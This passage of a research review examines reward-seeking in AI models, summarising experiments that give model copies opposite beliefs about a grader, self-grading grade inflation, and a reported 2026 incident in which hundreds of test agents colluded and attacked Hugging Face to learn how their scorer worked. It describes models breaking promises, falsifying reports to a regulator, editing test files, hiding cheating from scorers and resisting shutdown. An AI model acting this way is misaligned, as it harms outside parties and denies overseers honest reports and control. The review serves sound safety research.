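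Their model also implies that training should tend to remove self-deception that leaves the real reward unchanged. For example, an AI system might want a high number in the log file where the developers record its rewards. If it edits the log but not the number that the training program uses, it gets what it wants, but training does not reinforce the edit. Other motives, which lead to behavior that training does reinforce, will gain influence at the expense of this one. If the system can't reach the log, it has to raise the number by doing well at its tasks, so the motive survives. Training can therefore leave behind systems that would deceive themselves but have never had the chance, and it would reinforce a system that had falsified the number used in training.

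Mallen and Shlegeris mention that a model might instead value some pattern of its own internal activity that training has tied to success, much as happiness is tied to success in people. Such a model would behave much like a reward-seeker at work, but it would agree to enter Nozick's experience machine, which simulates whatever experiences its user wants.

Whether a model ends up with a motive depends on more than how well that motive scores in training. Reinforcement learning starts from a model shaped by human writing, and it can't strengthen a trick that the model never tries. Many current models probably finish training without discovering ways of cheating that would have earned more reward. A model that was penalised for a clumsy cheat early on might never try a subtler one that would have worked. Developers also test models before release, and may not release one that openly chases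 reward. The argument is therefore a reason to check trained models for reward-seeking rather than assume they have it.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's models. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. The team came from OpenAI and from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour.

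Whether a model has such goals is hard to measure because a grader normally rewards what the developers want, so a model that follows the grader acts like one that follows the developers. Telling the model in its instructions that the grader and the developers disagree doesn't solve the problem. Some models recognised these instructions as a test, and one reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

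Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed by training them on invented documents. For each preference they wanted a model to learn about, they generated about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader favours double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership favours single ones. The researchers trained one copy of a model on this set and a second copy on a set with the preferences reversed. The documents describe what each party wants but never how an AI responds, so the models have no behaviour to imitate.

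The documents include a second party with opposite wishes so that the model's behavior isn't misread. In early trials, they described only one party's wishes. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that writes what the grader likes might only be inferring that users like it too. It can't be making that inference if it believes that users want the opposite.

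The measure is a difference between the two copies:

gap = R(grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, other party wants f)

R is the share of attempts in which the copy does f (for example, uses double quotation marks). A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the other party, and a model that ignores both has a gap of about 0.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's freely available model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. It did less well with the user-pleasing version on three other sets of tasks, where that version leaned slightly towards the grader. They think this happened partly because that version had learned its role poorly and partly because the original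 model already leaned towards the grader.

They then tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3, saved at four points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the snapshots increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets and uneven on the other two. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gap between the two changed much less.

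The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so another version of the experiment tested honesty. In it, a supervisor has the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model must then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

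| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high under one belief as under the other for the late snapshot, and about twice as high for the early one. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

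The late snapshot was already breaking its promise at a rate close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finished tasks changed little. After learning that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time. But a model that is honest because it thinks honesty is rewarded may stop being honest when it thinks something else is.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the files that tested their programs. Højmark and colleagues compared each with its original on a choice between two ways of building a list, averaging over the three parties that they set against the grader. For gpt-oss-120b, the shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating model. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company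 Moonshot, it was only 2 in the original and 15 in the cheating model. The documents never mentioned test files, so a narrow habit of editing those files would not explain why the cheating models shifted further towards the grader's preference. The training had changed something more general, though the size of the effect depended heavily on the model.

The evidence is tentative because the o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in ways nobody intended. The snapshots are also of unfinished models, and later safety training might have changed their behavior.

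A more important limit here is that the method doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means, for example to avoid being modified. The two could start to behave differently as soon as the grader lost its power over them. The first might look for another source of reward or try to seize the old one, while the second would no longer need it. A model might also just have a habit of doing whatever graders like, with no further aim. The tests recorded the models' behavior without rewarding it, so a model that followed the grader may have thought that a reward was at stake, or may just have been doing what had worked before.

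Some evidence comes from studying models' internals. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where neither the instructions nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation had some influence on what the model did. These findings don't establish that either model wanted to tamper with the grader.

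### Models that set their own reward

In Africa and Ting's experiments with Llama and Mistral, a model graded its own work from 0 to 1, and that grade served as its reward. In a second arrangement, the model still graded its work, but its reward came only from an outside measure of quality. A third arrangement had no self-grading. Because the first two differed only in whether the grade was the reward, any extra inflation of the grades in the first must come from using the grade as the reward.

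The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news stories in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade a model gives itself minus its average accuracy. On summaries, inflation reached about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't, so separating the grade from the reward removed about 40% of it. The rest was overconfidence, which the models showed even when it didn't raise their reward. On the film reviews and the arithmetic, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, separation left almost no inflation, or even grades somewhat below accuracy.

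This can happen without the model wanting reward. The training rule compares each reward with a running average of recent ones. If the average is 0.6 and the model gives itself 0.9, the rule strengthens everything the model has just done, in proportion to the difference of 0.3. That includes both the summary and the grade, so the rule strengthens a bad summary graded 0.9 as much as a good one with the same grade. Before long, nearly every grade is close to 1. The average then rises close to 1 too, so the difference shrinks to almost nothing and further training changes the model very little.

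This process clearly illustrates Turner's point, because it would produce a nearly perfect reward in a model with no concept of reward. The result also looks a little like Bach's idle machine, since Llama mostly gave up on the task and training no longer pushed it towards anything else. But the models could only write answers and grades, so even a model with the goal of keeping its easy rewards would have had no way to defend them. Unlike Llama, Mistral kept doing the task, and it got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

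A follow-up could test whether a trained model inflates its marks out of habit or to get reward, by telling it that an outside grader now sets its reward. A model aiming for reward should start working on its summaries again, while one acting only from habit would keep giving itself top marks.

Africa and Ting don't think separating grades from rewards will be enough for more capable models. Such a model might understand that people use its self-assessments to decide whether to trust or deploy it. It would then have a reason to inflate them even if they didn't count as reward.

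### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The laboratory experiments leave out almost everything an agent might do to protect or improve its score. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had far more options, and they used them to break into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, examined what the agents were trying to achieve.

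OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The test's developers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its programs. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work. They held back from relying on it because they expected the scorer to read a record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked, and came to hope that Hugging Face held clues. METR concluded that learning about the scorer was a stronger motive than stealing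 solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that it was the reason agents gave most often for joining. Others wanted answers to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure that the group could share.

Hundreds of agents attacked a company to get past a check that they wrongly believed OpenAI had set up. As far as METR could tell, they could have handed in their answers and passed. The attack was reward-seeking in the sense that Højmark and colleagues use, on a much larger scale than in their experiments. The agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, so a misunderstanding of what their developers wanted doesn't explain it well.

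This can also fairly be called seeking control for the sake of a score. The agents tried to get into other people's computers because they expected this to help them pass, and an agent with almost any goal that depended on passing would have had the same reason. It is less clear whether they had input-based goals. An agent that wanted to succeed at its task, and defined success as the scorer's verdict, would have done much the same as one that wanted the score itself. The agents were trying to make the scorer accept their answers, and METR does not describe them trying to fix a reward at its maximum and guard it indefinitely, as Cohen and colleagues' agent would.

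The agents also did not put their own survival first. Some took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, and some crashed or deliberately ended their own runs to give the others information. Unlike Ring and Orseau's reward agent, these agents expected a score after they had finished, so being switched off was not in itself a loss for them.

It is harder to explain why agents gave up that score if each cared only about its own. Some had little to lose because they believed they had already disqualified themselves or almost used up their budget, and the agents that recruited volunteers sought them out for this reason. But METR also found a general inclination to help fellow agents. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, and they may have taken one another's requests as instructions. Agents that share an interest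 in beating the scorer can gather resources as a group even if individual members are willing to be sacrificed.

These conclusions about motive rest on the agents' written reasoning, most of which no person has read. There was so much of it that METR relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search and summarise it. METR's investigators found that these copies often adopted the outlook of the agent they were reviewing, and could not rule out deliberate deception by the copies. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the incident can't show that rewards taught the agents to care about scores. That explanation does fit Greenblatt's report that the agents tried hard to hide their cheating from the automated scorer but rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

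### Whether reward-seeking makes models resist shutdown

Højmark and colleagues measured how beliefs about the grader affect coding style and honesty, but not whether the models that cared most about the grader were also the most likely to resist shutdown or acquire resources. They cite a 2026 study in which Schlatter and colleagues found that unfinished tasks led some leading models to resist being shut down. This result fits a model whose goal is its score and one whose goal is to finish the task equally well, since both have a reason to keep running until the task is done.

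Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader could help show whether the model resists shutdown for the sake of its score. Researchers could teach one copy that the grader gives full marks for work completed after a shutdown order, and the other that it gives none, while keeping both copies' beliefs about what the developers want the same. If only the first copy resisted, its resistance would depend on the score. If both resisted equally, the score would not be the reason. The same comparison would work for resources, with one copy taught that the grader rewards results however the model obtains its computing power, and the other that it fails any model that takes more than its allotted share.
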